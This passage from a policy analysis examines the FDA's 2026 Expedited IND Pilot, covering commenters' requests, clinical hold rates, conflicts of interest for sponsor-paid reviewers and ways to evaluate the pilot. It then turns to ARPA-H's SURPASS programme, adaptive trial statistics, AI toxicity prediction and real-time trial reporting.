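The National Center for Health Research's *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026) opposes the pilot most firmly. The centre, a nonprofit that studies the safety and effectiveness of medical products, argues that FDA has not shown that its 30-day review is a major barrier. FDA's drug centre received 1,410 initial INDs in fiscal year 2013 and put only 125 of them (8.9%) on hold. More than half of those became active within a year. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason for the holds, and sponsors could have avoided many of them by following existing guidance.

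The group also notes that innovative drugs spent a median of about 8.3 years in clinical development between 2010 and 2020. Saving six months before the first trial would be equal to about 6% of that time. But HHS also wants to influence where the first trial takes place, and six months may matter a lot for that.

The 8.9% figure is harder to interpret than the group suggests. Few INDs would end in a hold if FDA's review were no obstacle, but the same would be true if sponsors feared a hold so much that they did months of extra work to avoid one. The figure therefore can't settle whether Mikhail is right about over-preparation. It does undermine FDA's choice of fewer holds as its first aim, since nine in ten sponsors don't get one anyway.

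The group submitted its comment on 21 July, before the webinar, when FDA had said much less about the period before filing. The group's request that FDA publish current data on the causes of delay is still a good one.

#### Newer figures on holds

The 2013 figure is old and covers only the drug centre. Later numbers vary widely by product.

| INDs | Period | Share put on hold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
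| Initial INDs at the drug centre | Fiscal 2013 | 8.9% (125 of 1,410) | National Center for Health Research |
| INDs at the biologics centre | Fiscal 2021 | 26% | RAPS |
| INDs at the biologics centre | Fiscal 2022 | 22% | RAPS |
| INDs at the biologics centre | Fiscal 2023 | 13% | RAPS |
| INDs at the biologics centre | First three quarters of fiscal 2024 | 8.4% | RAPS |
| New cell and gene therapy INDs | 2021 to 2023 | 21.5% (126 of 585) | Outsourced Pharma |
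| INDs for botanical drugs | Up to 2020 | About 25%, including withdrawals | *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* |

The biologics figures come from RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024), and the gene therapy count comes from Outsourced Pharma (2024). *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* reports the botanical share, which was about the same for cancer drugs as for others.

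The drug centre has no comparable recent rate. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reported that the centre ordered 380 holds in fiscal 2022, the most in 12 years and up from 234 in 2018. That total includes 121 partial holds and may include holds on trials that had been running for years. According to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*, the centre received 1,960 INDs in 2025. If it received about as many in 2022, the hold rate for new INDs was at most about 19%, and probably well below that.

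The biologics centre's hold rate fell by two-thirds in about three years without any QRIs. Christopher Joneckis, an official there, credited early meetings with sponsors, staff training and new procedures for ordering holds. If the meetings caused most of the drop, FDA already has a simpler remedy than the pilot. But the new procedures may also have led reviewers to order fewer holds for the same problems, in which case the files may not have improved much.

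The gene therapy figures offer some support for the QRI idea. Peter Marks, who then ran the biologics centre, said the many holds on these products were partly due to inexperienced sponsors and INDs that lacked key information. An experienced adviser could help with both. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that reviewers may start asking questions on the 29th day, and that some trials never come off hold. Earlier feedback would help in these cases, with or without a QRI.

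### What the commenters wanted

Drug companies had more doubts about the QRIs than about FDA's aim. *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's expedited IND pilot* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported the views of PhRMA; the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), which represents biotech companies; and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents developers of cell and gene therapies.

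Several other commenters could gain from the pilot. ACRO's members could earn fees as QRIs. The members of MassBio (2026), the Massachusetts biotech association, include start-ups that might use QRIs and hospitals that might become QRIs. Harvard's MRCT Center (2026) offered to take part. The USC Schaeffer Institute's *Comments on Expedited Investigational New Drug Program; Request for Information* (2026), a letter from two policy specialists, dealt mainly with reforms outside the pilot. The table gives the main requests on four subjects.

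| Group | Choosing QRIs | Drugs to include | Small companies | Wider reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhRMA | Open rules for selection, certification and oversight | – | – | Explain how the pilot fits with pre-IND meetings |
| BIO | Decide who accredits them, and consider a mock review as a test | – | – | Consider other ways to tackle delay |
| ACRO | Published qualifications, with appeals and removal for poor work | – | Use CROs, on which they already rely | 14-day review for simple cases, and a final single-IRB rule |
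| MassBio | The same procedures and standards for all | All types | Reserve places and publish fees | Faster early meetings, and time to fix problems before a hold |
| MRCT Center | Allow partnerships and specialists | Familiar types first | Subsidies or vouchers | More early meetings and simpler Phase 1 guidance |
| USC Schaeffer Institute | – | – | – | Update old guidance and support seamless trials |
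| National Center for Health Research | Relevant experience for newer types of therapy | Exclude high-risk products or add safeguards | Include them, with standard fees | Better guidance, templates and pre-IND advice |

#### Who could be a QRI

BIO wants QRIs to review only the IND, without also providing ethics boards or trial sites, because these roles require different skills. This would make qualified institutions easier to find and remove one conflict of interest, but it would also remove the part of the pilot where FDA expects some of the largest savings. MRCT Center and MassBio prefer a compromise in which a QRI could work with an outside board or site but would not have to own one.

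ACRO claims that only CROs are ready to support commercial INDs. It says that university hospitals mostly file research INDs, for which FDA is more flexible about data, and that they are among the slowest to start trials. ACRO gives no figures for either claim, but it asks FDA to publish results separately for each type of QRI, which would show whether it is right.

MassBio worries that QRIs will disagree. If one would tell the lung company that it needs to test its drug in a second animal species and another would not, the company's timetable depends on which one it hires. Common standards would help, but they are hard to write for drugs that nobody has tested before, and those are the drugs on which companies most need advice.

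#### Familiar drugs or difficult ones

MRCT Center would start with small molecules and well-understood biological medicines, in simple trials with a single objective. FDA could then judge the QRI process without new scientific problems complicating the result. This is a sensible design, but judging by the hold figures, those drugs seem to have the least room for improvement. At the webinar, FDA mentioned rare diseases, cancer, and cell and gene therapies as areas of interest. Sponsors in those areas probably need more help, and a mistake there could do more harm.

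The lung tablet shows how hard it would be to draw the line. It is a small molecule, so it belongs to the MRCT Center's first group. But no earlier drug has acted on its target, so someone using the National Center for Health Research's approach might treat it as high-risk.

#### Fees and secrets

Small companies have the most to gain from a QRI but are the least able to pay one. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine warned that the pilot could favour larger sponsors that already know the right institutions. This affects much of the industry, since emerging companies started 68% of trials in 2025, according to data from the research firm IQVIA cited by ACRO. Reserving places for these companies would get some of them into the pilot, but only subsidies or low fees would help after it ends.

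Companies also have to trust the QRI with their secrets, and a leak could destroy most of the value of a company with only one drug. A QRI that specialises in lung disease might advise two competitors. MRCT Center notes that the QRI could use what it learned from one when advising the other, even if both contracts forbid it. The center also notes that QRIs lack FDA's legal duties and experience in keeping such information separate.

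#### Reforms that don't need a pilot

In the USC Schaeffer Institute letter, Lowell Schiller and Barry Liden warn that a pilot with so many new features will take longer to show results than simpler reforms. They want FDA to start by updating its 1995 guidance on Phase 1 INDs and its 2000 guidance on clinical holds. New guidance would help every sponsor at once. It could also make the lighter data requirements more permanent, since FDA has so far explained them mainly on web pages.

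More early contact with FDA was another common request. BIO had asked for it before the pilot existed, in *Strategies for Enhancing FDA as Global Gold Standard* (2025). The biologics centre's record suggests that early contact works. But more meetings would take up reviewers' time, and FDA proposed QRIs partly because its reviewers are already short of it. MassBio fears that the pilot itself could draw reviewers away from ordinary INDs, on which most sponsors will still depend.

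### If the sponsor pays the adviser

FDA expects sponsors to pay QRIs directly once the pilot ends, and says it will not set or collect the fees. The National Center for Health Research calls this an inherent conflict of interest. A QRI that wants repeat business has a reason to play down a worrying animal result or accept a dose that is too high. The conflict would be worse if the same institution also ran the trial and its ethics review.

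Companies already pay consultants to help with INDs, and few people object, because FDA knows that the consultant works for the company. The payment becomes a problem when FDA starts to trust the adviser's opinion and does less checking of its own.

BIO, by contrast, mainly fears that the pilot will add a layer of work because FDA will review both the QRI's advice and the underlying data. The more FDA relies on the QRI instead of repeating its checks, the more time it saves, but the greater the risk to volunteers if the QRI is biased. FDA has promised full oversight and faster review but hasn't explained which of its own checks, if any, the QRI's work would replace.

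#### Evidence from other paid reviewers

Commercial IRBs are the closest comparison, since companies pay them to review the ethics of their trials. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, invented a medical device company and a risky study of a gel for use after surgery. One commercial board, Coast IRB, approved the study unanimously, while two other boards rejected it. Coast closed soon afterwards.

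The test shows that a paid board can fail badly, but three boards are too few to show how often this happens. Hospital boards have conflicts too, because hospitals earn money from trials. In 2023 GAO recommended that the government examine how to measure whether IRBs protect participants, so there is a lack of good evidence that commercial boards do better or worse.

A second comparison is with medical devices. Since the late 1990s, makers of many low- and moderate-risk devices have been able to pay an accredited outside reviewer to send a recommendation to FDA, which then makes the decision. FDA staff repeated so much of the reviewers' work that the agency undertook to eliminate routine re-review, in an agreement with the industry that took effect in 2017. This supports BIO's fear of duplication more than it supports fears about safety. But these devices resembled earlier products, so the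 outside reviewers had an easier job than a QRI would have with a new drug.

The best evidence on payment comes from a randomised experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013). Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit.

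The experiment suggests that how outside experts are paid can change what they report, and that better rules can fix much of the problem. The comparison with QRIs is imperfect, because judging a toxicology file is less clear-cut than measuring smoke, QRIs have scientific reputations to protect, and FDA would also see the data.

#### Possible safeguards

Critics and supporters of the pilot agree on several protections. MRCT Center would ban fees that depend on the IND being cleared or the trial starting sooner. It would also separate the people who help plan the drug's development from those who judge whether the file is ready. The National Center for Health Research wants FDA to receive the QRI's unedited assessment along with the sponsor's reply, so that a company can't quietly remove a criticism.

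These rules would address the most obvious pressure, but a QRI would still know that it may not be hired again if it is difficult. Gujarat addressed this by taking the choice and payment of auditors away from the factories. FDA could do something similar by assigning QRIs from an approved list and paying them from a common fund, but it has ruled out handling the fees. Fully rechecking a random sample of QRI assessments would be easier, and would also show FDA which institutions it can trust.

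### Would anyone know if it worked?

In its request for comments, FDA asked when it should call the pilot a success, and gave the first successful IND as one possible answer. One successful IND would be very weak evidence that the pilot worked, because about nine in ten INDs at the drug centre cleared without a hold in 2013.

Even 20 cleared INDs in a row would be weak evidence, because at a hold rate of 8.9% this would happen by chance roughly one time in six. To detect a halving of the rate with the usual 80% power, FDA would need about 490 INDs in the pilot and as many outside it. For cell and gene therapies, where holds have been more common, it would need about 180 in each group. A first pilot will probably have far fewer INDs than either number.

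Time to the first dose is a better measure. HHS's fastest and slowest cases in the stage before filing are almost 700 days apart, which suggests a standard deviation of very roughly 175 days. If the whole path varies by about that much, 15 programmes in each group would be enough to detect a saving of six months, but detecting a saving of two months would take more than 130 in each. A small pilot could therefore confirm the sort of benefit HHS has advertised but would probably miss a smaller one.

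FDA also has to decide when the clock starts. MRCT Center wants it to run from the sponsor's first contact with a QRI until the first volunteer receives a dose, so that it includes time spent working with the QRI.

The pilot needs a comparison group because so much else is changing. FDA has cut its manufacturing requirements and is reconsidering animal studies for everyone, so INDs may get faster without any QRIs. The biologics centre's hold rate was already falling. If FDA had started a similar pilot there in 2021 and compared 2024 with the years before, it could have credited the pilot with a drop that would have happened anyway.

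MassBio wants FDA to publish a baseline for comparable Phase 1 programmes before the pilot starts. The MRCT Center would compare safety in the pilot with safety in similar trials outside it. Both would help, but the comparisons could still mislead. The companies that apply may be better organised than those that don't, FDA may pick the most promising of them, and reviewers may give pilot files extra attention that they could not give to every IND.

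If more qualified sponsors apply than FDA can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and also track those not selected. This would cost little and make the two groups similar at the start. FDA could also give some of the unselected sponsors the extra feedback without a QRI. If they reached their first dose as quickly as the selected sponsors, the QRI's fee could be avoided, along with the concern over who pays it.

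## September to December 2026: The pilot opens to applicants

FDA announced the final design of the Expedited IND Pilot on 15 September 2026, 22 days after the comment period closed. Sponsors had until 30 October to apply, and FDA intends to notify successful applicants by 18 December. No participants were known as of early December.

FDA's announcement is slightly misleading about what the pilot could speed up. FDA (2026) writes that first-in-human trials can take up to two years to complete in the United States, but the pilot covers the work before a trial begins, so it would not shorten the trial itself. pharmaphorum's *FDA unveils framework for its expedited IND pilot* (2026) applies the two-year figure to the IND process. Nguyen applies it to the whole period from the pre-IND meeting to the start of the Phase 1 trial, which is the closest of the three to HHS's figures.

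pharmaphorum also reports that the pilot aims to save six to 12 months, although FDA attributes that saving to its lighter manufacturing requirements, which any sponsor can use without joining the pilot.

### Six weeks to find a partner

In June, FDA proposed to set up a network of QRIs. In the final design, each sponsor finds its own "prospective" QRI and the two apply together. FDA could later create a formal accreditation system and a network, according to pharmaphorum.

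This let FDA start quickly, because it did not have to certify anyone first. But a company that waited for the final design had only 45 days to find a QRI, agree terms and apply. Mikhail had described the joint application in August, so well-informed companies could start looking earlier. Companies that already worked with a suitable hospital or CRO had the biggest advantage, as the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine had feared. Location probably helped too. MassBio says Massachusetts has 15.7% of the American drug pipeline, and its start-ups are close to some of the country's leading research hospitals.

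The FDA's programme page lists the same kinds of institution as in June (FDA, 2026). Nguyen writes that these institutions must still have experience with all three parts of an IND and help to open a Phase 1 site. Wicks reports that officials at the August webinar also wanted expertise in clinical pharmacology, regulatory affairs and anything specific to the drug.

FDA wants QRIs to give "risk-proportionate judgement" and to encourage standards suited to the phase of the trial, but QRIs may have a reason to be more cautious. Nguyen expects FDA to use the pilot's results when it decides which institutions qualify permanently, and suggests that a clinical hold could count as a sign of bad advice. Counting holds this way would discourage a QRI from approving a weak file to please its client, but it would also make the QRI afraid of holds, as sponsors are now. It would then be safest for a QRI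 to advise the lung company to test its drug in a second animal species, even if FDA would have accepted one. FDA could reduce this problem by also crediting QRIs for unnecessary studies they prevent, and by allowing for the difficulty of each drug.

The programme page covers conflicts of interest alongside the characteristics FDA wants in participants, so conflicts probably affect selection. FDA had already ruled out handling the fees, so sponsors will presumably pay them directly. pharmaphorum's account of the design doesn't include the number of places.

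### The lung company's route through the pilot

Suppose FDA selects the lung company and a university hospital that will act as its QRI. Based on Nguyen's account and the order that Mikhail set out in August, the process would run as follows:

1. **Nonclinical studies.** The hospital's toxicologist reviews the company's plans and results and makes recommendations. The company sends this part of the IND to FDA with questions, such as whether one animal species is enough, and can ask for a meeting.
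2. **Manufacturing.** The company does the same with its data on the tablets. It might ask whether results from a representative batch are enough to show that the tablets will last four weeks.
3. **Clinical protocol.** The company now knows which doses look safe and how many tablets it can make. It drafts the protocol and sends it to both FDA and an ethics board.
4. **Formal filing.** The company updates all three parts and submits the complete IND, which starts FDA's 30-day review.
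5. **First dose.** If FDA does not order a hold, the trial can begin as soon as the ethics board has approved it and the site is ready.

The company gets three chances to change its plans before filing, compared with one in the ordinary process. Nguyen gives no deadline for FDA's replies during these stages, and the length of the wait could determine whether the pilot saves any time. If FDA took 60 days to reply on each part, as it may when a company requests a pre-IND meeting, the three rounds would take about six months. The company could do other work while it waited, but starting an expensive animal study before hearing whether FDA wanted it would be unwise.

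It is also unclear how far the company could rely on the replies. FDA writes in its September announcement that it will "review and accept" individual components, which sounds like a decision on each one. In its summary of the pilot, it writes "accept and review", which could mean only that it will receive them and give an opinion. The second reading fits better with what officials said at the webinar, and it would mean FDA could still object to the toxicology after the company files.

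Nguyen hopes the early feedback will shorten the 30-day review. The formal limit will stay, but FDA could clear more pilot files before the 30 days are up, which requires no rule change.

#### What an early start on ethics and contracts could save

Nguyen reports that FDA now expects participants to get their ethics review before the IND clears. How much time the lung company saves depends on when the ethics and contract work starts. Suppose ethics review takes five weeks, the hospital contract takes 12, and the two run at the same time.

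| Ethics review and contract talks begin | Wait after FDA clears the IND |
|---|---|
| When FDA clears the IND | 84 days |
| When the company files the IND | 54 days |
| 60 days before filing | None |

The best case saves almost three months, nearly all of it from settling the contract sooner. An early ethics review alone would save nothing here, because the company would still be waiting for the contract. FDA has no power over the contract, but a QRI that runs its own trial site might be able to agree on one quickly. The hospital may still be reluctant to set a budget from a draft protocol that could change after FDA's review.

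### Which requests FDA adopted

The final design is close to the June proposal, and the main improvement is in what FDA plans to measure.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the final design |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the time until the first dose | MRCT Center | Mostly adopted, because FDA will measure the time until the trial starts |
| Explain how rolling submission works | MRCT Center | Partly adopted, with feedback on each component before filing |
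| Offer more early contact with FDA | BIO, MRCT Center and others | Partly adopted, for companies in the pilot |
| Set open rules for certifying QRIs | PhRMA | Postponed until after the pilot |
| Let QRIs specialise | MRCT Center | Apparently not adopted, because QRIs need experience with all three parts of the IND |
| Keep QRIs out of ethics review and site work | BIO | Not adopted, because QRIs must help to open sites |
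| Review simple INDs in 14 days | ACRO | Not adopted as a rule, though FDA can still finish early |

ACRO had also asked for a workshop with companies and research institutions before the launch, but FDA's timetable left little time for one. A workshop might have clarified the rules and helped sponsors and QRIs find each other.

The final design also leaves a problem that Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) pointed out in July. If companies get rolling feedback only by working with a QRI, the pilot offers little to a company whose own staff can already prepare a good IND. Such a company would have to pay for advice it does not need in order to talk to FDA more often. Ropes & Gray also warned that working with a QRI could delay filing and offset some of the time saved later.

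Mwango Kashoki of the CRO Parexel was more optimistic, telling pharmaphorum that the pilot could bring a "meaningful shift" towards data suited to each phase. CROs such as Parexel could earn fees from the pilot. The lighter data requirements apply to all sponsors, not just those in the pilot, so the pilot will cause such a shift only if QRIs persuade companies to use them.

### How FDA plans to judge the pilot

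FDA will look for four results, according to Nguyen:

- better INDs
- fewer clinical holds and requests for more information in Phase 1
- earlier discovery of scientific and regulatory problems
- less time before Phase 1 trials start

The list is better than the three hypotheses from June because it includes the time until a trial starts, which matters most to patients and investors. The omission of a shorter FDA review, one of the June hypotheses, is a small loss.

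FDA had not decided how to measure these results when Nguyen's column appeared on 27 October, three days before applications closed. It can still choose good measures before the first INDs arrive, but some data may be hard to recover later, such as the date when a company planned its first toxicology study or the studies it would have run without a QRI.

FDA needs to define the starting point with particular care, because its programme page and announcement differ. On the programme page, the period FDA wants to shorten begins with "IND-enabling activities", the toxicology and manufacturing work needed for an IND. In the announcement, it begins when a company identifies the drug, which could be years earlier. FDA also needs to define the start of the trial. The lung company might open its site in March, sign up a volunteer in April and give the first tablet in May, and any of these could count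 as the start.

The pilot could reduce holds without making trials faster. Suppose the tablet contains a worrying impurity that takes four months to remove. In the ordinary process, FDA might find it after the company files and order a hold. In the pilot, FDA might find it earlier, and the company would remove it before filing. FDA would record one fewer hold, but the first volunteer would get the tablet sooner only if the company could do other necessary work during those four months.

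Judging whether an IND is "better" is also hard. The reviewers will know which INDs came through the pilot and will have commented on them in advance, so they may find them clearer. FDA could ask reviewers who had no part in the pilot to score a mix of pilot and ordinary INDs without telling them which is which.

### What had happened by early December

Diamantas reported significant interest in the pilot at the annual meeting of Friends of Cancer Research, a drug policy advocacy group, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*. Interest is weak evidence of demand, because asking about the pilot is much easier than finding a QRI and submitting a joint application.

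FDA does not appear to have published the number of applicants or named any participants by early December. It had until 18 December to notify them, so the lack of an announcement does not suggest a problem. Diamantas left on 4 December, so FDA will make the final choice under Brenner.

In August, BioCentury reported that companies would start submitting INDs in 2027. Those that file early in the year will probably reveal little about the pilot's main benefit. If a company asked for its first feedback on 18 December and took HHS's average of 380 days to file, its IND would arrive in January 2028, or in July 2027 if the pilot saved six months. Companies that file before July 2027 will mostly have planned their animal studies before they joined, too late for a QRI to advise them against unnecessary ones.

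These early cases could make the pilot look better or worse than it is. They will look very fast if FDA counts from the day a company joined, but much like ordinary INDs if it counts from the start of the toxicology work.

### What the pilot can show

The pilot will test whether sponsors, QRIs and FDA can work together in this way. FDA will learn how long its replies take, whether sponsors follow the QRIs' advice, and how often it disagrees with that advice. Even ten participants could reveal a serious practical problem, such as QRIs repeatedly recommending studies that FDA considers unnecessary.

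Showing that the pilot saves time is harder, because its participants are not typical. They volunteered, found a partner quickly and won a place. Many may run their trials at hospitals they have worked with before. Start-up at familiar sites was 69 days shorter on average in the Tufts survey, so the pilot could appear to save weeks even if FDA's feedback made no difference.

Nguyen writes that FDA is giving priority to certain applications, so it is apparently not choosing purely by lottery. The unsuccessful applicants will therefore be an imperfect comparison group.

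If the pilot saves time, FDA can partly work out why from the dates of each stage. A shorter wait between clearance and the first dose would suggest that the early work on ethics and contracts helped. But every participant gets both QRI advice and FDA feedback, so FDA could not tell which of them shortened the time before filing.

FDA may also be unable to offer the extra attention more widely. At three rounds of feedback each, 20 participants would need 60 rounds, while the 1,960 INDs that the drug centre received in 2025 would need 5,880. Unless QRIs save reviewers a lot of work, a successful pilot could become slower as more companies joined. FDA could check for this by recording the hours its staff spend on each pilot IND and each ordinary one.

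A small pilot also cannot show that the new process is as safe as the old one. Even if one in ten of these trials seriously injured a volunteer, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no such injury in 20 trials. The National Center for Health Research wants FDA to publish the deficiencies that QRIs miss, along with holds, fees and financial ties. It also wants an independent evaluation. Missed deficiencies would be a more useful warning than injuries, because FDA could count them before anyone took the drug.

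## From 30 September 2026: Trials without phases, AI simulation and real-time data

The Expedited IND Pilot covers a drug's path up to its first dose. On 30 September 2026, while sponsors were still applying to join it, HHS (2026) announced SURPASS (Simulation-augmented, Real-time Platform Adaptive Seamless Trials), a research programme on the trials that come afterwards. Under the programme, ARPA-H will pay teams to test drugs in experimental kinds of trial.

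### What SURPASS will fund

Each team must include a drug sponsor, and the winners will get money and support for five years, according to Owens (2026), in *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*. Teams will probably also include hospitals, biostatisticians and companies that predict a drug's effects by computer. ARPA-H wants new ideas in three areas:

- trials without separate phases, which would be faster and need fewer patients
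- analysis of the data while a trial is still running
- automation of routine trial work

The solicitation describes clinical development as "a continuous learning system rather than a sequence of disconnected trials" (quoted in Jensen, 2026, *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*). Five days after the launch, the physicians' group Doctors for America issued a critical statement, *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026), which said HHS had not told the public how much money was involved.

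ARPA-H doesn't need a new rule to try this, because federal regulations already allow trial phases to overlap. Each drug will still need an IND and ethics approval. FDA helped to plan the programme, and its manager, Daria Fedyukina, told Owens that "there won't be any surprises for regulators". That lowers the risk that a team spends years on a design FDA dislikes, but FDA will still judge each drug on its results.

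Trials without phases aren't new either. The first trial of the cancer drug pembrolizumab began in 2011 as a small dose-finding study and grew to more than 1,200 patients. FDA approved the drug in 2014 based on one part of that trial. But pembrolizumab visibly shrank tumours within months, in patients who had few other options, so a drug for a chronic lung disease would be a harder test of this approach.

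### The lung tablet in a seamless trial

Suppose the lung company has finished its first safety trial and knows which doses people can tolerate. It would normally run a Phase 2 trial to choose a dose, stop, plan a Phase 3 trial, and start again with new patients. In a seamless adaptive trial, it runs both phases under one protocol, which sets out in advance when the statisticians will look at the data and what they may change.

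The company starts with 200 patients, 50 on placebo and 50 on each of three doses. After three months, an independent committee looks at the results.

| Group | Patients who improved, out of 50 | Serious side effects | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 20 | 1 | Continue |
| Low dose | 21 | 1 | Drop, because it barely beats placebo |
| Middle dose | 28 | 2 | Continue |
| High dose | 29 | 8 | Drop, because it adds more harm than benefit |

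The trial then enrols another 150 patients on the middle dose and 150 on placebo. After every patient has completed a year, 110 of the 200 on the tablet (55%) and 80 of the 200 on placebo (40%) have improved. If the drug were useless, a difference this large would occur by chance in about one in 800 trials.

The seamless trial used 500 patients. Separate trials of the same size would have used 600, because the first 100 patients on placebo and the middle dose would not have counted in Phase 3. The company also avoids the gap between the two phases, which can last many months.

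The early decision can be wrong. With only 50 patients in each group, a dose that truly raises the improvement rate from 40% to 55% has about a 6% chance of looking no better than placebo. A company that drops such a dose may never learn that it worked.

#### The cost of choosing a winner

Picking the best of three doses also makes a useless drug look better than it is. If all three doses are useless, one of them will usually beat placebo by luck, and the results from its first 50 patients then count in the final result. With the usual threshold of 0.025, the chance of a false success rises from 2.5% to as much as 4.4%.

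The company can correct for this by using a stricter threshold of about 0.014 at the end. But a stricter test is also harder for a good drug to pass. If the true improvement rates are 55% and 40%, the trial's chance of success falls from about 86% to 80%. Restoring the 86% chance would take roughly 33 more patients in each group. That uses up two-thirds of the 100 patients the design saved, so the main benefit of the seamless trial is time.

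### Why looking early is risky

SURPASS also aims to analyse data continuously, but each extra analysis gives an ineffective drug another chance to appear to work by luck. Suppose a company tests one dose against placebo in 400 patients and analyses the results after every 80. If it declares success the first time the p-value falls below 0.025, the real false-positive rate is about 7%. With ten analyses, it would be about 10%.

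Statisticians solved this problem in the 1970s. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that is extremely strict at first and close to the usual one at the end. Either method keeps the false-positive rate for the whole trial at 2.5%.

| Look | Patients so far | Chance of a false success by now, without correction | Pocock's threshold | O'Brien and Fleming's threshold |
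|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 2.5% | 0.008 | 0.000003 |
| 2 | 160 | 4.2% | 0.008 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 240 | 5.4% | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 320 | 6.3% | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 400 | 7.1% | 0.008 | 0.021 |

Pocock's method makes it easier to stop early, but the company must be ready to enrol about 20% more patients if the trial runs to the end. O'Brien and Fleming's method needs only about 3% more. Later methods let statisticians change the timing of the interim analyses without losing control of the error rate. A company can therefore analyse its data frequently and keep its statistics sound if it commits to a plan before it sees any results.

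Doctors for America says that designs which keep adapting are hard to interpret. Even a well-planned trial is hard to interpret if it stops early, because it tends to exaggerate the benefit, as an underpowered trial does. Under O'Brien and Fleming's rule, the lung tablet would have to beat placebo by about 25 percentage points to succeed at the second look, even if its true advantage were only 15.

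### What simulation adds

The safest use of simulation is to test a trial's design before the trial starts. A statistician can simulate the lung trial 10,000 times, assuming the tablet doesn't work, and count how often the trial still succeeds. FDA already expects this for complex adaptive designs, where no simple formula gives the error rate.

Real patient records can make the simulation more realistic. Researchers at Weill Cornell Medicine have built EmulatRx, a group of AI agents that use such records to simulate and refine a protocol, according to GMJ News' *Multi-agent AI system accelerates clinical trial design using real-world patient data* (2026). A system like this could show the lung company how many patients it would lose by excluding people with heart disease. It could not learn what the tablet does from the records, because nobody in them has taken it.

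A model can also predict how each patient would do on placebo. The trial still assigns patients at random, but the analysis adjusts for the predictions, which removes some of the noise. If the predictions correlate at 0.5 with the real outcomes, the company needs about 25% fewer patients, and at 0.3 it needs 9% fewer. A bad model does little harm here, because its predictions are equally bad for both groups.

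#### Borrowed placebo patients

Replacing placebo patients with old data is riskier. Suppose the lung company enrols 100 placebo patients and borrows the results of another 100 from earlier trials. If 35% of the earlier patients improved but 40% of the new ones did, the combined placebo group looks worse than it should. A useless tablet then has about a 7% chance of success, three times the usual rate. Statisticians can give the borrowed results less weight when they differ from the new ones, but with only 100 patients to compare, they may not notice a difference of five percentage points.

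Simulated patients can't reveal a side effect that nobody has put into the model, so Doctors for America worries that smaller trials would miss rare or delayed harms until many people were taking the drug. A trial of a few hundred people will usually miss a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. The worry applies less to borrowed placebo data, because a company could use them to shrink the placebo group and still give the drug to as many people as before.

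The group wants ARPA-H and FDA to publish their criteria for validating models and to require independent review. It also opposes using proprietary algorithms that outsiders cannot examine. These requests are reasonable, particularly for a model that replaces human data, though they matter much less for one that only helps to plan a trial.

### Can a computer predict toxicity?

SURPASS relies partly on models that other ARPA-H programmes are developing. The most ambitious of these programmes, CATALYST, is meant to produce AI models of the human body that predict how it absorbs and clears a drug and whether the drug will harm it. ARPA-H's *CATALYST ISO DRAFT*, an early version of its call for proposals, sets the goal of replacing the "poorly predictive" animal studies that companies run before an IND.

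Animal studies are imperfect. In 2000, Harry Olson and colleagues examined 150 drugs that had proved toxic in people, and found that animal studies had given a matching warning for 71% of them. Rodent studies alone gave one for 43%. Because every drug in the sample was toxic in people, the study couldn't measure how often animal studies raise false alarms.

Computer models have done well on one narrow problem, predicting which drugs cause dangerous heart rhythms. In 2017, Elisa Passini and colleagues at the University of Oxford simulated the effects of 62 drugs on human heart cells and correctly classified the risk of 89% of them. But researchers understand the electrical currents in heart cells unusually well and can measure a drug's effect on each one in the laboratory. They know much less about how drugs injure the liver or set off the immune system.

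Predicting whether a drug will work is harder. Insilico Medicine, a company that develops drugs with AI, reported in 2023 that its model had predicted the results of Phase 2 trials with 79% accuracy. This is better than guessing, but by less than it sounds, because most drugs fail at this stage. Predicting failure every time would be right for about 65% of typical drugs.

Trial results for drugs that AI helped to discover support the same conclusion. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 such drugs had succeeded in Phase 1, well above the industry average, but only four of ten had succeeded in Phase 2, which is about average. The samples are small, and some of the companies may have chosen familiar targets. Still, AI seems so far to have helped more with making safe molecules than with choosing ones that treat the disease.

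Today's AI models are much stronger than those in these studies and may well predict better, but they would have no human data on the effects of blocking the lung tablet's target. CATALYST could help the company most by predicting how the body clears the tablet, which depends more on the tablet's chemistry than on its target.

Even an accurate model will flag some safe drugs as toxic. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are dangerously toxic, and a model flags 90% of these and 10% of the safe ones. It would flag nine toxic drugs and nine safe ones, and miss one toxic drug. A company could use such a model to decide which drugs to study first, but the model's results would be a poor reason to skip all further safety tests.

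### FDA's real-time trials

FDA had begun a related experiment before TrialBlazer. In late April 2026, it announced that two trials had started reporting results to the agency in real time, according to HHS. AstraZeneca and Amgen were the first drug companies to take part. FDA also asked for comments on a larger pilot planned for that summer.

Normally, hospitals send their data to the sponsor, which analyses them and later submits the results to FDA. In the new trials, software from Paradigm Health checks patients' electronic records for agreed signals and sends any it finds to both the sponsor and FDA. Paradigm's chief executive, Kent Thoelke, says this takes days, compared with months in an ordinary trial.

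FDA receives signals rather than the full records. Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, who chairs the drug company Biocon, described the signals as summary figures, such as the rate of side effects or the share of tumours that respond. This protects privacy and gives FDA less to read. It also makes FDA depend on the software to detect problems, at least until it asks for the underlying data.

Real-time reports could save the lung company time in its first trial. If it tested five doses in turn and spent four weeks checking the data before each increase, cutting each check to one week would save 12 weeks. It would still have to wait long enough after each dose for side effects to appear.

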